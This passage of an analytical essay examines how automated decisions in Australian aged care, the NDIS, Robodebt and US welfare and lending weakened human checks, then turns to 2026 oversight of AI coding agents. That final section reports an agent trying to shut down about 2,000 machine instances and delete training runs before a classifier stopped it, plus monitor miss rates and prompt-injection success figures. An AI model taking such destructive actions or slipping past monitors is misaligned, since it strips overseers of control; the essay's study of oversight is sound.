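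The department can't have saved much on staff. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the department's five-year assessment contracts at A$1.5 billion, or roughly A$1,500 per assessment at about 200,000 assessments a year. An assessor who has already done the interview needs little extra time to record a disagreement, but a higher funding level costs the government money for as long as the person receives care.

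The department says aged-care funding is limited and standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. This is a reasonable argument, since a generous assessor in one town could leave less money for people with the same needs elsewhere. But the department also saves money when the tool places someone too low, and the older person, their family or a hospital bears the loss. According to the petition, its author's partner, who has a brain tumour, went from level 3 of 4 under the old system to level 3 of 8 under the new one, and could no longer afford the physiotherapy that helps them stay upright.

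### What the department tested

The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023. It also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the classification algorithm. But Aged Care Guide, a directory and news site, reports that a Senate hearing revealed nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both accounts could be true, because a trial of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and people can answer them, but not whether the resulting funding covers what a person needs.

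The tool combines 11 existing questionnaires and scales that researchers have validated separately. According to an expert critique in the trade publication Aged Care Insite, the errors compound when the department puts them together. If each of the 11 independently misjudged 5% of people, 43% of people (1 − 0.95¹¹) would have at least one wrong result. This is not an error rate for the whole tool, because many of those mistakes would not change anyone's funding level and some would cancel out. Measuring that rate would take a study of whether the tool predicts the services people turn out to need, and according to the critique, no such study exists. The critique also suggests that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would.

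While assessors could still adjust results, the department could have checked the software at little cost by asking independent clinicians to examine a sample of the cases in which a trained assessor had overridden it. But officials could not tell a parliamentary inquiry how many times the staff responsible for decisions had challenged the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The inquiry also heard that notes typed into free-text fields did not count towards the final assessment, so assessors had no useful place to record something that the questions did not cover.

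### Reviews and the Ombudsman's report

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, told the Senate in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that people had asked for 834 reviews by March 2026. That is about 0.4% of the 200,000 assessments a year, although the two figures cover different periods. By comparison, Cigna had expected 5% of its patients to appeal.

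Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 review requests. Reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, so they changed 59% of those they ruled on. As with other appeals, that share is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. The other 317 requests, more than half, ended without a ruling because 215 people withdrew and 102 had no legal standing.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. In June the government began a rapid review of the priority algorithm, according to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026). The government also changed how people could get assessment errors corrected, but HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes the change as inadequate. A 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had assigned him,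 according to HelloCare.

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors could not replace a result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not see how particular answers led to results. The department had published information about the classification algorithm three weeks earlier, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment. The Ombudsman also objected that the department had based its trials and consultations on earlier versions of the tool and the legislation. HMRC had made much the same mistake when it piloted one process and then ran another.

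The investigation found that the system was badly supervised, but it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. It expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, 14 months after assessors lost the power to override results. An independent review of both algorithms should follow in the first half of that year.

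Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had already introduced a bill to restore the override. The petition says the Senate passed it and the government is blocking it in the lower house. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation in November 2026, but cautions that an override would not repair the scoring. That is true, but overrides would at least give the department a record of where the scoring seems to fail.

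### How the NDIS sets a disability budget

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 750,000 Australians. The agency that runs it already uses software to draft and cost plans, but staff can amend the drafts. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, obtained a November 2025 staff briefing in which managers said software would generate the plans with far less human involvement.

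| | Existing planning | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Includes medical reports that participants collect | An interview and a questionnaire; staff need not consider independent medical evidence |
| What the software produces | A draft plan | The budget |
| What staff may change | The draft, before they finalise it | Nothing in the budget, but they may ask for a new assessment |
| What the appeal tribunal may do | Change the plan | Order the agency to assess the person again |

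Under the new model, an assessor holds a "guided semi-structured conversation" with the participant, then uses a questionnaire about their home and personal circumstances. People with complex needs may have further assessments, such as for home modifications. The assessor checks the information with the participant and enters it into I-CAN, a tool for measuring support needs that the Australian disability sector has used for 20 years. The system then generates a budget, and another official, the delegate, approves it.

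An agency spokesperson said that this "is not an automated system" because trained and accredited assessors would conduct the assessments. That fairly describes the interview but not the budget. A director told staff that the budget was "not a recommendation" and that the delegate could decide only whether the assessor had completed the assessment correctly.

Suppose an assessor records a person's needs correctly, but the formula sets a budget of A$60,000 when their support costs A$80,000. The delegate would find no mistake in the assessment to send back. A tribunal that agreed with the participant could only order another assessment, and the same answers would produce the same A$60,000. The delegate can catch an assessor's mistakes but not a mistake in the formula, which could affect everyone with similar needs.

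In the year to June 2025, NDIS participants brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal, 76% more than the year before, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of cases. The tribunal could fix the plan itself in each case. Under Robodebt, a successful appeal at least corrected the debt in question. According to the legal advice that managers described, the new model would weaken even that individual remedy.

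The agency argues that the model will reduce human error and make plans more consistent, and that participants will no longer need to spend time and money collecting medical reports. It points out that a government review of the NDIS received thousands of submissions asking for simpler, more consistent assessments. Some staff at the briefing agreed that greater consistency would help participants. If two planners would give the same person very different budgets, letting planners amend drafts also has a drawback, because their changes could make plans less consistent.

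I-CAN's long record supports its use for measuring needs, but does not show that a budget calculated from those measurements will be enough to meet them. The new assessors may also have different backgrounds from those who built up that record. The Centre for Disability Studies, which accredits I-CAN assessors, normally requires a clinical or similar professional background and considers other applicants individually. The agency planned to start with its own employees, for whom a health background would be "highly desirable but not mandatory".

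### The 2026 amendment

The government also wants to slow the scheme's growth. The 2026 budget forecast A$37.8 billion in NDIS savings over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). That is about A$12,600 a year for each current participant, far more than the agency could plausibly save on planning staff. Most of the money must therefore come from tighter eligibility, smaller budgets and other restrictions on spending. The automation clauses in the same bill have a different stated purpose, "high quality, efficient and timely services", according to the government's explanatory memorandum.

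Brennan and her co-authors accepted that automation could help achieve this, but thought the bill went further than any previous Australian law. As introduced, section 59B(4) let the agency's chief executive use computer programs for decisions that involve discretion or an evaluative judgement. Checking whether someone's name is in a database of citizens requires neither, and a computer may well do it better than a clerk. It is much harder to decide by lookup how much support a person reasonably needs.

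Section 59C(2) let the minister add kinds of decision to the list by legislative instrument, without a new Act. The critics wanted Parliament to keep that power. They also read section 59B(11) as limiting merits review, in which a reviewer can replace a wrong decision with a better one. They asked for the bill to preserve that right wherever a human's decision would have been reviewable, and to let officials correct automated decisions. The bill included some duties on notice and transparency, but Brennan and colleagues considered these minor compared with the protections it removed.

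Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 with the support of the main opposition parties, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) describes the bill passing amid denials about automation. The final Act may differ from the clauses that Brennan and colleagues criticised in May. The agency had planned to introduce the new budget model in stages from mid-2026, but in late August it told participants that they could keep using their plans as usual and that many reforms would come later.

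### What Robodebt changed

The aged-care tool drew scrutiny sooner than Robodebt had. The Ombudsman, who had not questioned Robodebt's legality in 2017, investigated the tool within six months of the override's removal and publicly criticised the department. Critics could also now point to Robodebt, and Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's own aged-care advisory panel, used it to explain what was wrong with not letting assessors depart from the algorithm.

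The Royal Commission's call for a general law on automated decisions has had less effect. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024, but by May 2026 it had published neither a report nor recommendations. Parliament had been authorising decisions by computer one Act at a time, and by 2024 there were 46 such provisions, many without safeguards. The Ombudsman found that the health department had not followed the Royal Commission's recommendation to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules behind them and offer a clear way to seek review.

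Problems also continued with an older system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for suspending or cancelling payments to jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the employment department's cancellations under the framework had been unlawful. The report was subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", and the 2026 budget listed the framework as a liability that the government could not quantify.

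The NDIS bill avoids that failure by obtaining legal authority for automation in advance. Robodebt's officials had told the Cabinet that they needed no new law, so asking Parliament openly is an improvement. But legal authority does not make a formula accurate, and it may make an inaccurate one harder to stop. Robodebt ended because income averaging could not lawfully prove a debt, so no court had to work out how many of the debts were wrong. A disabled person whose budget comes from a formula that Parliament has authorised could not use that argument, and would probably have to show that the formula had got their own needs wrong.

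## What made weaker checking acceptable

Ignorance of the risk cannot be the main reason organisations weaken their checks, because Australian officials knew how Robodebt had ended when they removed aged-care assessors' power to override automated decisions. Other explanations fit only some of the cases.

| Case | Saving promised | Check removed | Evidence accepted at launch | Who bore the errors | Error rate found | Time to correction | What forced it |
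|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early credit scoring | Loan officers' hours | An officer's reading of each application | Tests on past loans | Lenders (bad loans); applicants (wrong refusals) | Critic's estimate: about 90% of prime applicants below the cut-off would have repaid | Periodic revalidation | Lenders' own losses |
| Low-document mortgages | Cheaper underwriting, no total | Proof of income | A credit score validated over about two years | Investors, borrowers, lenders | Defaults 10–25% higher just above a score of 620 than just below | About ten years | Investors' losses |
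| Indiana | $340–380 million over ten years | A caseworker for each family | A pilot that was already going badly | Clients | 19.4% of decisions, up from 5.9% | Two years | Federal officials, a new agency head |
| Michigan | No published target | An investigator's enquiries | No known accuracy test | Claimants | 70% of unappealed fraud findings | 22 months | Public criticism, lawsuits |
| Place-based policing software | More crime prevented per patrol | An analyst's map | The seller's before-and-after figures | Residents | Over 99% of predictions in Plainfield matched no reported crime | One year to eight or more | No visible benefit, protests |
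| Robodebt | A$1.1 billion | Pay records from employers | A count of the debts that averaging produced | Claimants, later the government | Over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones | Over four years | Court cases |
| Child Benefit | £366 million over five years | Payroll records, before suspension | A pilot of a different process | Families | 59% of suspended claimants eligible | Two to four weeks after problems emerged | Calls, press, Parliament |
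| Aged-care funding | No published target | The assessor's override | Trials of earlier versions | Older people, families, hospitals | Not measured | Uncorrected after a year | Ombudsman's report, so far without success |

The error rates count different things, so nobody should rank the cases by them.

### Promised savings and overloaded staff

Robodebt is the clearest case of officials booking savings before any test. A draft proposal from December 2014 had x's in place of a savings figure, but its checklist already recorded that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about that draft. Four weeks later, and four months before the pilot, a draft briefing for the minister estimated A$1.2 billion in savings and debts, which "would more than off-set the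 cost of all other proposals". Giving up income averaging would therefore have left the whole package short of money.

Indiana also announced its savings before its pilot. HMRC based its forecast on a completed pilot but still dropped the payroll check. Booked savings don't always keep a bad system in use. Indiana cancelled the contract in less than three years, even though it had promised savings of hundreds of millions of dollars.

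A backlog of flagged cases better explains how Robodebt began, but Britain's DWP had a similar backlog and hired thousands of reviewers. One difference may be that when someone did not reply, DHS could still calculate a debt by dividing the tax office's annual income figure by 26, whereas a DWP risk score did not show how much a claimant should receive. A backlog is probably most dangerous when software can make a default decision in cases that staff don't have time to review.

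Overload explains little in the other cases. HMRC could have waited for experienced staff, and an aged-care assessor finishes the interview before the software produces a result.

### Silence counted as proof

Under the Indiana, Michigan, Robodebt and Child Benefit systems, people had to disprove a finding or supply documents to keep their money. Murray Kimber, a branch manager at DSS, wrote in November 2014 that the Robodebt plan would "place the onus on the individual customer". He added that the plan had sounded acceptable as a broad concept until his colleagues looked into it.

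This arrangement saves work and makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 owe money, and 40% of each group reply, as roughly 40% did in the Robodebt pilot. Of the 700 who owe nothing, 280 reply and clear themselves, while the other 420 don't reply and receive a debt. Together with the 300 who do owe money, that makes 720 recorded debts, an apparent hit rate of 72%. The true rate is 30%, and more than half of the debts are false.

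HMRC had a reasonable argument for asking flagged families to prove their eligibility. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC thought this compared favourably with making every family reconfirm its eligibility from time to time. With 6.9 million families receiving the benefit, it was probably right. But the argument only supports asking for evidence, and HMRC stopped the payments before anyone had time to answer.

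Systems that shift the burden of proof onto the people they affect are not always weakly tested. Lenders validated their scorecards, even though they left applicants to get errors in their credit files corrected. Police software that picked out squares on a map did not shift the burden of proof, because residents of those squares had nothing to disprove.

### What happened to the people who did not appeal

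Some of Robodebt's planners thought that appeals would correct wrong debts. Michigan's later review of fraud findings that nobody had appealed provides unusually good evidence on this approach. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Staff reviewed the other 62,784 and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. They reversed 85% of the findings that software had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator.

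Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People with strong cases therefore seem to have appealed more often, but most of those who didn't appeal were not fraudsters either. The state auditor found that the agency's notices were too poor for people to appeal in time.

According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals behind the 70% figure concerned people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They may have owed the benefit back, but they did not owe a penalty of four times that amount.

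Appeals might still discourage mistakes if the organisation that made the mistakes had to pay for the hearings. In Indiana, private contractors employed the call-centre workers, but the state had to hold and pay for the hearing when a client challenged a refusal (Eubanks, 2013, *Caseworkers vs computers*).

### The seller's figures and the organisation's own

Police departments mostly relied on the seller's claims about how well its software worked. Fair Isaac also supplied much of the evidence for its own scorecards, but lenders could check its promises against their customers' repayments. A seller's evidence seems to do the most harm when the buyer has no results of its own to compare it with. Officials themselves devised income averaging and HMRC's enquiries, so a seller's exaggerations cannot explain those cases.

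After launch, organisations tended to track measures that hid errors. HMRC could tell auditors how many ineligible claims it had stopped, but not how long eligible families had waited on average to get their money back. Indiana's contract had many targets for speed, which encouraged premature refusals. But speed figures also helped reveal problems there. Government Technology's *Feds Suggest Indiana FSSA Halt Welfare Automation Pilot* reports that federal food stamp officials recommended delaying the rollout because applications were taking too long. Without those figures, the system might have spread to more counties.

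Lenders also judged their systems by money, but a bad loan lost them money, so that kind of error showed up in their accounts. The accounts did not show when a lender had turned away an applicant who would have repaid.

### People with little power to complain

Many of the people in these cases were poor, unemployed, ill or old, and could not easily fight a government. Mortgage investors were in a stronger position and had their own statistical models, but for years they bought loans with little or no proof of income.

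The power to complain seems to affect how long weak checking lasts more than whether it starts. HMRC dropped the payroll check without consulting families. Their ability to complain did not prevent this, but it helped get the check restored within weeks. Robodebt, however, continued for almost three years after its victims' stories reached the national press.

None of these explanations covers every case. The most consistent pattern is that organisations that weakened their checks could pass much of the loss from errors to someone else, at least for a while. That cannot be a sufficient explanation, because welfare agencies could already do this when caseworkers made the decisions. Automation let the agencies reach a decision without doing the check first.

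### Why early lenders kept testing

A store that bought a scorecard in the 1960s usually kept its customers' debts, so it lost money if the scorecard was bad. It could often find out within months whether the scorecard worked, because many defaults on small loans happen early.

The legal incentive in Regulation B probably mattered less, because Fair Isaac was already building scorecards from lenders' past loans 16 years before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the regulation implements.

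The mortgage boom is a rough test of what happens when the lender no longer bears the loss, because subprime lenders were selling most of their loans. Regulation B still applied and credit scores still ranked borrowers by risk, but lenders asked for much less proof of income. The test is only rough because borrowers also take longer to default on mortgages than on store cards, so lenders lost some of the quick feedback at the same time.

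Bubb and Kaufman gave good reason to doubt that loan sales caused the jump in defaults at a credit score of 620, but their evidence counts less against the broader claim about the boom. Rajan and his co-authors found growing errors in default models, which fits that claim, although changes in the economy could have caused some of those errors.

### Were people better in the first place?

An organisation might have been right to stop relying on people if they had been making worse decisions than the software. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared experts' judgements with predictions from a formula or statistical table. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%, with little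 difference in about half. The formulas' advantage remained when the experts were more experienced.

Medical diagnosis is less clear-cut. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that doctors and rules probably differ because they draw the line between ill and healthy in different places. A method that sends more people home usually misses more disease, so which method is better depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does compared with a false alarm, as well as on accuracy.

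Grove and his co-authors compared ways of combining information, but much of what automation removed in the benefit cases was a way of getting it, such as ringing an employer or asking a claimant why two figures differed. A formula may well be more accurate than a compliance officer when both have the same fortnightly pay records. But Robodebt's formula had only an annual total, and no method of combining data could have shown when the person earned the money. The research therefore gives good support to credit scoring but very little to Robodebt.

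Bail is a harder test for human judgement, because judges have long experience and see the defendant in person. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past cases from New York City, where judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant will return to court. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that cases reach strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. They took the people lenient judges had released, let the program choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, and compared the results.

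In these simulations, the program could have cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. In the New York data, "crime" mainly means missing a court date.

Those gains are large, but they are upper limits from a simulation that assumes the program's choices take effect. Judges may also have aims that the program ignored, such as keeping a parent out of jail. As in lending, wrongful refusals are hard to detect, because a jailed defendant cannot show that they would have turned up for court. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes Keith White, who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Someone can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

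Indiana's caseworkers seem to have been better than their governor claimed. Federal figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011) show that the state wrongly refused or closed food stamp cases less often than the national average from 2001 to 2007. However, people often waited hours to see someone. IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* reports that 4.38% of welfare claims were mishandled before the contract and 18.2% two years into it.

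However, more staff effort may improve accuracy only slightly. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Stamp Program Certification Costs and Errors, 1989-2005* (2008) estimated that spending 10% more effort on deciding claims, or about $35 per household, would reduce an index of errors by only 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 15.1%. On that evidence, an agency could trim its checking a little without making many more errors. But Indiana took away each family's caseworker, a far bigger change than the estimate covers.

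### Human review in name only

Cigna could say that a doctor signed every refusal, and HMRC could say that an employee carried out every suspension. Many governments now require similar human oversight of their algorithms. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and harder to hold the agency responsible for it.

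*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen that illustrates the first problem. Participants read a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and made a decision. Seeing the score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions. They anchored on the score instead of weighing it against the file.

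Experts may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the outcome. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, and other studies of this kind that did find bias reported much weaker effects. A laboratory result about laypeople predicting reoffending is therefore weak evidence of what a trained fraud investigator would do.

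Cigna's doctors had so little time that their expertise did not help patients much. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 80 full-time doctors. A rule that requires a doctor's signature but sets no minimum review time allows the insurer to keep reviews at 1.2 seconds.

Better software may make reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer has to stay alert through about 99 correct results to catch each mistake, and those correct results give the reviewer good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

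*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. An organisation can make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, require a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, limit their workload, and audit a sample of cases where they agreed. Each remedy takes staff time, which reduces the saving that made automation attractive.

None of these measures would help a reviewer who has to apply a bad rule or has no power to change the result. Most of the wrong findings that Michigan's investigators let through seem to have come from the agency's own practice of averaging wages. Aged-care assessors now cannot change a result, even when they see exactly what is wrong with it.

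Green would rely less on the individual reviewer and more on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the case before the system went into use. This would have caught Robodebt if officials had told the truth about averaging. It might not have caught the Child Benefit error, because HMRC changed its process after the pilot and did not tell the board that approved its data sharing. Approval therefore needs to lapse when the process changes.

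### How often does this happen?

Royal commissions, auditors and class-action lawyers produced much of the evidence on these cases, and they mostly investigate things that have gone wrong. An agency whose automation works attracts little attention. The cases can therefore show how verification standards fall, but not how often. Carr names Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho as states with troubles like Michigan's, but a longer list of failures can't establish how common they are without a count of the states that automated successfully.

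The food stamp programme comes closest to providing that count, because federal officials measure its errors in every state. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme, found that 10.96% of refusals and closures were wrong in 2008 and 9.41% in 2009. Payment errors fell to 4.36% in 2009, the lowest on record. States had been computerising for decades by then, and after 1980 the federal government paid up to 75% of the cost. Computers in general had evidently not ruined the accuracy of food stamp decisions, and Indiana looks like an outlier.

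Simpler rules may have reduced errors more than computers did. The Economic Research Service estimated that simplifications Congress authorised in 2002 cut its error index by 4.4 percentage points, far more than a modest increase in staff effort would have.

An older audit by GAO, the federal government's auditor, examined seven automated food stamp systems in five states. The systems helped workers avoid or detect some kinds of error but did not deliver all the expected benefits, such as lower staff numbers. Such unexciting results rarely make the news. The systems assisted caseworkers rather than replacing them, so the results offer little evidence of what happens when an agency removes the caseworker's check.

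Beryl Lipton's request to more than 50 agencies that had used predictive policing software turned up no validation studies. This is the nearest thing to a survey of how common weak testing was. It is better evidence on that question than any of the famous failures, because Lipton chose the agencies for having used the software, whether or not it had caused a scandal. However, it covers only one kind of system.

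By 2024, 46 provisions of Australian federal law allowed computers to make decisions, and only a few of the systems involved have become notorious. The others may work well, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

The record of scandals probably leaves out some failures too. Robodebt's victims received a bill and Child Benefit families saw a payment stop, but a borrower wrongly refused by a scorecard, or an older person placed one level too low by the aged-care tool, may never find out about the error. To measure how often cheaper automation leads to weaker checking, researchers would need a list of systems compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out, the evidence each organisation had at launch, and a sample of cases checked by hand.

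## How AI agents are checked in 2026

Police departments that bought prediction software rarely kept records that could have shown whether it worked. Companies that make AI coding agents have much better records. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code carries out a task by issuing commands, for instance to open a file, change it, run a test or upload the result. The software can log every command and whether a person approved it. Most agents so far are used for programming, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study of how people used its products up to early 2026.

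There are five main points at which someone can check an agent.

| Point of checking | What happens | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Testers set the model tasks and score the results | A lot at the start, none per task afterwards |
| Approval of each action | The agent waits for a person's permission before running a command | Seconds per command, for up to hundreds of commands a day |
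| Monitoring by another model | A second model reads each command and blocks risky ones | None, unless it blocks something |
| Review of finished work | A person reads or tries out the result before using it | Grows with the amount of work the agent does |
| Sampling | A person reviews some of the finished cases | As much as the organisation chooses |

Tests before release are a form of validation, and approving an action or reviewing a result is a case check. Sampling also checks single cases, but mostly to estimate how well the whole system works. Monitoring by another model has no close equivalent in the older systems. It reviews every action, as a caseworker might have done, but uses hardly any staff time.

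### Asking permission for every command

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default. Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of these decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. At ten seconds each, 200 of them would take about 33 minutes. That is little time for checking everything an agent does, but a user may need longer than ten seconds to work out what an unfamiliar command will delete.

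Users approved 97% of the requests. *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an earlier figure of 93%. Many users also stopped the requests from appearing. In the earlier usage study, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic took the increase as a sign of growing trust, but added that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their preferences. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals turned off entirely.

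Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

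The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. But the practice setting doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily, and that decline fits the research on automation bias. Users seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. When Claude presents a plan for the whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they do show that users read the plans.

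### A second model in place of the user

On 14 August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, though large corporate customers had to opt in at first. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, now checks each command before it runs and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent can then try a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

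The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had caught. Together they would have stopped 943, so on these figures adding human review to the classifier raises the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

At the rates in the experiment, human approval would let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the classifier would let through about 11. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% is still a lot of dangerous commands to let through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

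The announcement does not give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocks by mistake. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block, which seems low enough for users to tolerate. But without the false positive rate, nobody can work out what share of blocks are correct, and users who see mostly mistaken blocks might start overriding them.

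Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because another model did the grading, users chose their own mode, and a session might be flagged because the classifier had just stopped something, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

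Outside firms ran two more tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of the attacks worked on three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models with the check switched off, so the models themselves seem to have stopped most of the attacks. The effect of an automated check is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with a version of OpenAI's automated reviewer that the company has since replaced.

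Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agent and the check together, and customers who no longer have to click to approve commands can leave an agent running for hours. But unlike Michigan's unemployment agency and Robodebt's planners, it measured how well the human check worked before removing it as the default. Auto mode is a stricter check for the quarter of sessions that had started with no approvals, provided those users accept the new default. Only the careful users who had been reading every command lose a useful check, and they can switch back.

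Other developers also use models as monitors, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as common. However, the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

### Reviewing forty-five times as much code

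Auto mode moves much of the human checking to the end of the task. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished changes in the morning. Morning review works for code, which a team can reject before anyone uses it, but it would come too late for an action such as deleting a database. In one session at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that had tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 machine instances and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress.

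Anthropic's staff now have a lot of code to review. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to an amended version of the filing reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026).

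An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to read it at the same speed, if the amount of code to be read has grown in proportion. Engineers must therefore be reading faster, leaving some of the code to automated tests and other models, or not reading some of it at all. The totals don't show how much of each is happening. Claude also takes part in model evaluation and security audits at Anthropic, according to 金融界, so some of the checking has passed to the same model that does the work.

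The value of all this code is also unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which is much less than the 45-fold figure. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, which would be a remarkable increase. The Decoder considers the real gain in productivity uncertain. The amount of code also doesn't measure defects. If the number of mistakes per thousand lines had stayed the same since 2024, each engineer would now be responsible for 45 times as many mistakes.

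The same trend appears in a milder form among Anthropic's business customers. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for a colleague to approve). Keen users may have switched to auto mode first, so the mode may not have caused all of the increase. Somebody also still has to approve those pull requests, and reading them may take up the time saved on clicking.

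Software is much easier to check than benefit decisions. Programmers can write automated tests that run the code and compare its output with the right answer, so nobody has to read every line to find out whether it works. Indiana could not have used such a test to find out whether a family had really failed to cooperate. But automated tests find only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so a program can pass them all and still do the wrong job.

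### Acne prescriptions in Utah

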